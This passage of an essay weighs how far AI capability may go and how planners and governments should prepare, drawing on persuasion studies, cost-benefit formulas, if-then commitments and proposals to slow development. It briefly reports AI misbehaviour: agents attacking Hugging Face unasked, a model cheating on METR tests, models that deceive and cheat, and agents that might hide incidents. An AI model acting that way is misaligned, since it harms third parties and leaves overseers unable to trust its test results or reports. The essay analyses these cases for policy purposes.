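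This may partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. At 50 words every minute and a half, the best human debaters may be close to the limit of what is possible, or at least to what the AI models of early 2026 could do. But messaging apps don't impose that pace, and a person can't write 294 words in a second. Speed is one of the main advantages of digital systems, so it would be odd to exclude it when asking whether people are near the limit.

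The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change their opinion in a survey without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

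The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The study is therefore good evidence that AI can persuade people in writing better than experts can. It doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, because they were predicting how well AI could get people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild case of that compared with handing over one's savings or letting a stranger into a secure building. The participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas most people can just end it. No group of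 persuaders used AI while arguing, so the study didn't compare AI with people who were using AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor think matters most.

### When more intelligence stops helping

A powerful AI would have to do more than predict and persuade. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in any task, meaning how much a bit more intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same. Economists ask the same question about labour and land, where, for example, a farm with one tractor gains little from hiring a tenth driver.

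Amodei named several things that could hold an intelligent system back. Experiments take time because cells, animals and machines run at their own speed. Some data don't exist yet, and thinking can't replace them. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict. Laws, habits and distrust slow people down, and the laws of physics make some things impossible. He thought these obstacles would matter most at first, and that an intelligent system would gradually find ways around many of them, though never around the laws of physics. He still suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

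Thinking can be a small part of the job, as the first Covid-19 vaccines show. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on the design, and the other eleven months went mainly on testing and manufacturing.

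Whether intelligence could shorten the testing depends on why it takes so long. Suppose 4% of patients have a heart attack each year, and a trial compares a new drug with a placebo. To have a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect by the usual standard, the trial has to continue until about

42/(ln h)²

patients have had heart attacks, where h is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. If the drug cuts the risk by a quarter, h is 0.75 and the trial needs about 510 heart attacks. With 4,800 patients, that takes about three years. If an AI found a drug that halved the risk, about 87 heart attacks would be enough, and the same number of patients would provide the answer in seven or eight months.

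Better thinking before a clinical trial can make the trial much shorter. But researchers need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait that long to see it.

| Cause of delay | What more intelligence could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a drug | Discard weak candidates early | Uncertainty about how the drug acts in people |
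| Recruiting patients | Find suitable patients quickly | Patients have to agree |
| Waiting for results | Choose patients at high risk, or find an early sign of the outcome | The disease develops at its own pace |
| Rare harms | Suggest which harms to look for | Tens of thousands of people have to take the drug |
| Analysis and approval | Analyse the data and draft the application within hours | Regulators have to decide |

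An accurate enough simulation of the human body would remove several of these delays. No known law of nature forbids one, so most entries in the last column are practical bottlenecks. But researchers would have to check the simulation against real patients before anyone trusted it, which would take years for slow diseases. Measuring an early sign of heart attacks, such as a change in the blood, has the same problem, because researchers first have to show that the sign predicts them. AI research needs experiments too, but most run on computers, so they can finish much sooner than a trial that waits for people to fall ill.

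Governments can remove some delays without any AI. In 2020, companies ran stages of Covid-19 vaccine testing at the same time and built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to cover much of the cost. Infections were also so common that the trials produced results in months. A superintelligence might persuade officials to remove such delays more often, but officials would still make the decision unless they handed that power over.

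### A small advantage can be enough

None of these limits protects people from a more capable rival, because a rival only has to outperform them. Suppose a trader makes 10,000 even-money bets, each with a 51% chance of winning. The trader can't tell which bets will fail, but has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. By making far more decisions than a person can, an AI could turn a very slight advantage in forecasting into large profits, at least until competitors have similar systems.

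Power also doesn't always depend on seeing far ahead. A farmer with a heated greenhouse doesn't need to know next month's weather. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food and medicine once the estimated probability of a disaster passes a set level. A system that notices changes quickly and responds well can often manage with short forecasts, as a driver can cross a city without predicting the traffic an hour ahead.

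Persuasion may work in the same way. An effect of two points after several months would rarely change the result of an election, but it could decide a close one if an AI talked to millions of voters, and a campaign could repeat the conversations just before the vote. Reaching that many voters would be the hard part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is, and that platforms can demand proof of identity.

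Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. The distinction is useful because an AI with no money, machines or access to people could be brilliant and achieve very little. But people are already giving AI systems access to bank accounts, computer networks and laboratories because this makes them more useful. If both sides in a contest have equally good AI, neither may gain much over the other. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could then pass to the companies supplying the AI, which can decide what positions it argues for.

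## How should planners act while the question is open?

A hospital group deciding how much to spend on computer security over the next five years needs to know whether attackers will soon have AI that finds flaws in hospital software faster than the staff can fix them. It can plan for this without knowing whether superintelligence is possible. A theoretical barrier would help the hospitals only if it lay below that ability, so a barrier far above human level would not protect them. Even if the planners knew there was no barrier, they still wouldn't know whether such AI would arrive in two years or in fifty.

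Even if a barrier stopped AI at today's level, the hospitals would still have a problem, because today's AI would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect this to make existing AI abilities a commodity, with or without further breakthroughs. They mention an AI run that found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. If computing costs keep falling fourfold a year, a run that costs $100,000 today would cost about $100 in five years. Many more people could then afford to look for flaws, including some who would exploit them instead of fixing them.

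### When does preparation pay?

Let p be the probability that attackers will have much stronger AI within the five years, and C the cost of preparing for it. If such AI arrives and the group hasn't prepared, it loses L on average, counting the cases in which nothing bad happens. Preparation averts a share s of that loss. The expected cost is pL without preparation and C + p(1 − s)L with it, so preparation pays when

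p > C/(sL)

If preparation costs $1 million and would halve a loss of $50 million, it pays when p, the chance of much stronger AI, is above 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%. A manager who puts that chance at only 10% should therefore still prepare. The table shows how the threshold changes with the inputs.

| Case | Cost ($ million) | Share averted | Loss ($ million) | Preparation pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
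| Starting case | 1 | 50% | 50 | 4% |
| Larger loss | 1 | 50% | 500 | 0.4% |
| Smaller loss | 1 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Less effective preparation | 1 | 10% | 50 | 20% |
| Dearer preparation | 5 | 50% | 50 | 20% |
| Very dear preparation | 30 | 50% | 50 | Never pays |

Some measures are useful however AI develops. If better backups cost $1 million but save $800,000 by limiting the damage from ordinary criminals, the net cost is $200,000 and the threshold falls to 0.8%. If the backups save more than they cost, they are worth buying even if p is zero.

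Other measures are expensive mistakes if AI progress stalls. A hospital that stops training radiologists because it expects AI to read scans could be short of radiologists for years. If a stall would add $10 million to the cost in the starting case, the threshold for acting rises from 4% to about 31%.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows L. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI risk estimates have no proper foundation. Insurers can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor an exact model. They add that we may not know whether a policy would reduce the harm or increase it, which matters a lot for the calculation. If a measure has a 60% chance of averting half the loss and a 40% chance of increasing it by half, it averts only 10% of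 the loss on average, and the threshold is 20%.

A large enough L can also justify almost any spending. If the possible loss were $50 trillion, the formula would justify spending $1 million to halve it even if the chance of strong AI were one in 20 million. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 20 million from one in 20 billion, and an equally tiny chance that the spending backfires would cancel the benefit. Planners can therefore reasonably ignore probabilities that rest on no evidence. This reasoning does not apply to much stronger AI within a few years, which several official bodies and AI companies consider plausible.

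### How much disagreement must a plan survive?

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) considers it plausible that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate. Its scenarios for 2030 range from AI about as capable as it was when the paper came out in February to AI that broadly surpasses people. AI has improved a good deal since February, so the lowest scenario already looks too low, although progress could still stall from here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped guide, also considers a range from a plateau to rapid acceleration.

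Individual forecasts differ just as much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Chan and colleagues report that some experts expect AI research to be fully automated within the next few years. One Anthropic researcher resigned because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues allow that even human-level AGI might take longer than a few years.

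More evidence may not settle the question quickly, because people interpret the same evidence differently. CSET notes that some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to the arrival of spreadsheets.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the average or median forecast may be of little use to planners when growth is exponential, because small differences in the growth rate lead to enormous differences in outcome. If effective compute grows threefold a year, it will be 81 times as large in four years; if it grows tenfold a year, 10,000 times. A plan for something in between might suit neither case. Genewein and colleagues recommend using several models, tracking indicators and revising the forecasts often.

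The British government's science office, GO-Science, takes a similar approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", so that departments can test a policy against each. GO-Science expects AI to become more useful even if progress slows sharply, as people find new ways to build existing systems into products.

Google DeepMind has to choose what to build while the question is open, so it sets engineering requirements that account for its uncertainty. Shah and colleagues found no principled reason for AI to stop at human level, so they plan to use AI to help oversee AI rather than rely purely on human supervisors. Because they think powerful AI is plausible by 2030, they favour safety measures that engineers can add quickly to current systems. They also assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computation or research effort.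 This lets them prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave the special risks of superintelligence for later.

That last choice is sensible if the next few increases take years. But Shah and colleagues also think AI research might speed itself up, in which case "later" could be a few months away. Their assumption of gradual progress is about how much capability changes for a given increase in inputs, so it doesn't guarantee much time to react.

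Chan and colleagues plan mainly for that fast scenario. They want governments to do three things:

- Require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their AI is improving, how they spend their research budgets and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions.
- Develop ways to slow or stop dangerous work, including a speed limit on capabilities, secure and isolated networks for AI research, and international agreements that countries can verify.
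- Write emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, sudden unemployment, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI.

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the pioneers consider an intelligence explosion far from certain and don't claim that one is likely soon, but quotes their warning that once one begins, "the window for action may close". This is a good reason to develop tools for verifying an agreement before anyone needs the agreement. If progress stalls, reporting would be a fairly small burden, whereas a speed limit could be a large one, so the case for adopting each depends on different estimates.

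The researchers Field interviewed disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI must not cross, but nearly all favoured more transparency. A reporting requirement is therefore more likely than red lines to survive changes of government and expert opinion.

### Measures that help in every scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. In the formula above, the ordinary benefits of these measures cover much of their cost.

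Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids test their own systems with AI, and to pay security experts to find flaws. For biological weapons, they want better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on access to dangerous materials. Someone could get instructions for making a pathogen from an AI but would still need the materials, equipment and practical skill.

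They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful AI. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They estimate that freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to impose ever stricter controls on research and publishing. They point to the United States' attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

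People who disagree about where AI is going still support resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks resilience is not enough. He argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automated tools have been superhuman at finding some kinds of software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use them too. But those tools don't choose targets and attack them. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that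 hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Defenders can also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker needn't wait for a large organisation to adopt a new tool, and that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires. A few months of restricted access might be valuable if hospitals used them to fix their software, so restricting access and building resilience could work together. But some resilience measures conflict with planning for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly to promote competition, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They suggest pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

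### Commitments triggered by measured capabilities

Planners who don't want to spend money preparing for strong AI before it arrives could agree in advance what to do when it does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and would delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls the capabilities that trigger a commitment "tripwires." For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to extract those instructions.

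The approach suits people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects AI to stall can sign a commitment believing it will never require them to do anything. Google DeepMind already does something similar by setting capability thresholds, linking them to test scores, and adding protections when a model approaches one.

Whether it is better to prepare now or wait for a warning depends on how often the warning would come in time. In the starting case above, with a 10% chance of strong AI, preparing now has an expected total cost of $3.5 million. Waiting costs $2.6 million on average if the warning always comes in time, but $5 million if it never does. Waiting is better only if the warning comes in time in more than about 63% of the cases where strong AI arrives. If the chance of strong AI is 50%, that threshold rises to about 96%. These figures make waiting look better than it is, because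 they assume that late preparation works as well as early preparation and that there are no false alarms.

Real warnings could easily come late. METR's tests have become too short for the best models, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them. A model might also do badly because testers gave it poor tools, as happened with the earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores. To allow for such errors, a safe threshold has to trigger protections before a model clearly has the dangerous ability.

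Another worry is that people will move the tripwires. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what commitments somebody would have written in 2020. A likely trigger was AI that appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, yet development continued. The paper proposes acting as though those commitments had existed and pausing now. Researchers may have since learned which of these signs matter, but a company under commercial pressure could say the same about any tripwire. A commitment is more credible if an outside regulator measures the capability and can enforce the response.

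Hinton, Bengio and others have recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*, as *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* reports. A critic of that article objected that this amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The objection is strongest if the last steps before a dangerous capability happen quickly, and weaker if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, because developers then get several chances to stop.

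### Slowing down early

In his September essay, Amodei argued that it was time to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do once they were more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

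In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months, but Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of agents. Today's models sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study why and test remedies. A delay is therefore more useful if developers move people and computing power to safety research.

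In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for legislation including a speed limit on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. With a 90-day wait, a company could produce only about four such generations a year, however fast its AI did research.

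Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a smaller step, a 14-day wait that would allow up to 26 generations a year. The wait would hardly slow development if each generation took months, but it would matter if each took days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

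Delaying AI development could do great harm. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, delaying the cure by a year could lead to 500,000 more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, makes this point himself. Delay also gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

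These costs change the calculation because people lose the benefits of powerful AI only if it would have arrived. Suppose the delay in the starting case would also forgo benefits of G if strong AI were coming. Delay is then worthwhile when p(sL − G) is greater than C. If G is $10 million, the threshold is about 7%. If G is $25 million or more, delay is never worthwhile, even if strong AI is certain. So a high probability of strong AI isn't enough to justify slowing down, because the case also depends on how much harm the extra time would prevent compared with the benefits it would postpone. People who fear extinction have a strong reply that a disaster could permanently end the benefits, most of which a delay would only postpone.

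Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's first essay, but governments were less keen. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If only some countries slow down, the others may build the same systems with less care.

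Some critics think Amodei doesn't go far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits and risk reports will stop a company that wants to game them. He adds that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their secrets. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

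Amodei also has a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the second essay, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leading companies stay ahead. The six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, since no competitor had to match it. But Anthropic can end this experiment whenever it likes, so a government couldn't base a plan on it.

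### What should change a planner's mind?

The indicators below can help planners judge whether much stronger AI is likely within a few years. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that a limit in computing power, data, algorithms, money or system design could cause progress to plateau, so planners should watch more than test scores.

| What to watch | Expect faster progress if | Expect slower progress if |
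|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | AI does more of the work and new models improve faster | AI does more of the work but the pace stays the same |
| Research experiments | Small experiments reliably predict what works in large models | Only tests near full scale give reliable answers |
| Resources | Spending, chips and power supplies keep growing | Investors cut budgets or data centres wait years for power |
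| Unfamiliar problems | Models do well on new secret tests at the first attempt | Scores drop whenever examiners change the type of problem |
| Long projects | Agents finish months of work with vague goals and little feedback | Agents keep needing people to spot bad ideas |
| Reliability | Failures become rare even on jobs where one mistake is serious | Average scores rise but serious mistakes stay common |
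| Theory | Proposed barriers turn out to have gaps or exceptions | Someone proves a limit that binds all machines near human level on typical tasks |

Incidents belong on a separate list because they mainly change the estimate of harm. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something an outside evaluator might consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm. L should fall if such cases become rarer as models improve, and rise if agents get better at hiding them.

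How much a planner should revise an estimate depends on how much more likely an observation is in one future than in another. Suppose a planner gives rapid progress a 10% chance, so the odds are 1 to 9. An AI company then doubles its pace of improvement without adding people or chips, which the planner thinks is three times as likely if rapid progress is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. That would justify any measure with a 20% threshold in the table of costs. A record score on an old benchmark is likely in either future, so it should hardly change the estimate. Ten news stories about the same new model count as one observation.
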